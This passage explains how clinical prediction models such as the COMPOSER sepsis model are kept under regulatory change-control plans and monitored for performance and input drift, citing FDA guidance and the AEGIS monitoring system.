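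Manufacturers can also get certain model updates approved in advance through a predetermined change control plan. FDA's final guidance on these plans is *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025). The San Diego team set up a plan of this kind to trigger retraining if COMPOSER's performance fell below set limits, and had not needed it by the time of the study. Shashikumar and colleagues suggest using the weekly or monthly share of indeterminate cases as another trigger. This share is available immediately, without waiting for the patient outcomes needed to detect a fall in accuracy.

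*Strategies for Embedding Prediction Models in Clinical Decision‑Making Workflows* (2026) reports that neither American nor European authorities specify how to detect a decline in a model's performance, and that many health systems lack the infrastructure and expertise for routine monitoring. *AEGIS* (2026) proposes a system intended to meet both US and EU rules. In a test on public sepsis data, the system compared the distributions of inputs over successive rounds of updates and raised an alarm when a drift score reached 0.90. Its developers present the results as a demonstration of the oversight process, not as evidence that the sepsis model is fit for clinical use. Like the San Diego dashboard, this kind of monitoring can show that a hospital's patients have changed, but not which individual patients are out-of-domain.
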